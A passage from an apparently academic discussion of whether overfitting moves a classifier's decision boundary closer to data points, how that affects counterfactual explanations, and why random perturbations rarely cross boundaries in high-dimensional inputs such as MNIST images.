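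These results fit the idea that overfitting brings the boundary closer, but they don't separate the effect of overfitting from that of useful learning. The comparison uses training accuracy, which rises with both. A network that gives every input the same label has no counterfactuals, so the probability must rise somewhat as the network learns to separate the classes. It also rose for logistic regression, even though that model's flat boundary can't bend around individual examples.

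If overfitting does bring the boundary closer, it makes errors more likely, because b shrinks while t stays the same. An easily found counterfactual would then deserve more suspicion, even for tabular data. The coverage argument doesn't predict a difference between an overfitted classifier and a well-regularised one, since both can learn from the same data. Overfitting also isn't necessary for a close boundary, since leftover random weights produced one in the networks of Melamed and colleagues.

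The measure would be hard to use on images, because random changes rarely cross a nearby boundary. If ε is twice the distance to a flat boundary, a random change flips the label 26 per cent of the time with two variables and 5 per cent with nine. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the chance is less than one in 10^50.
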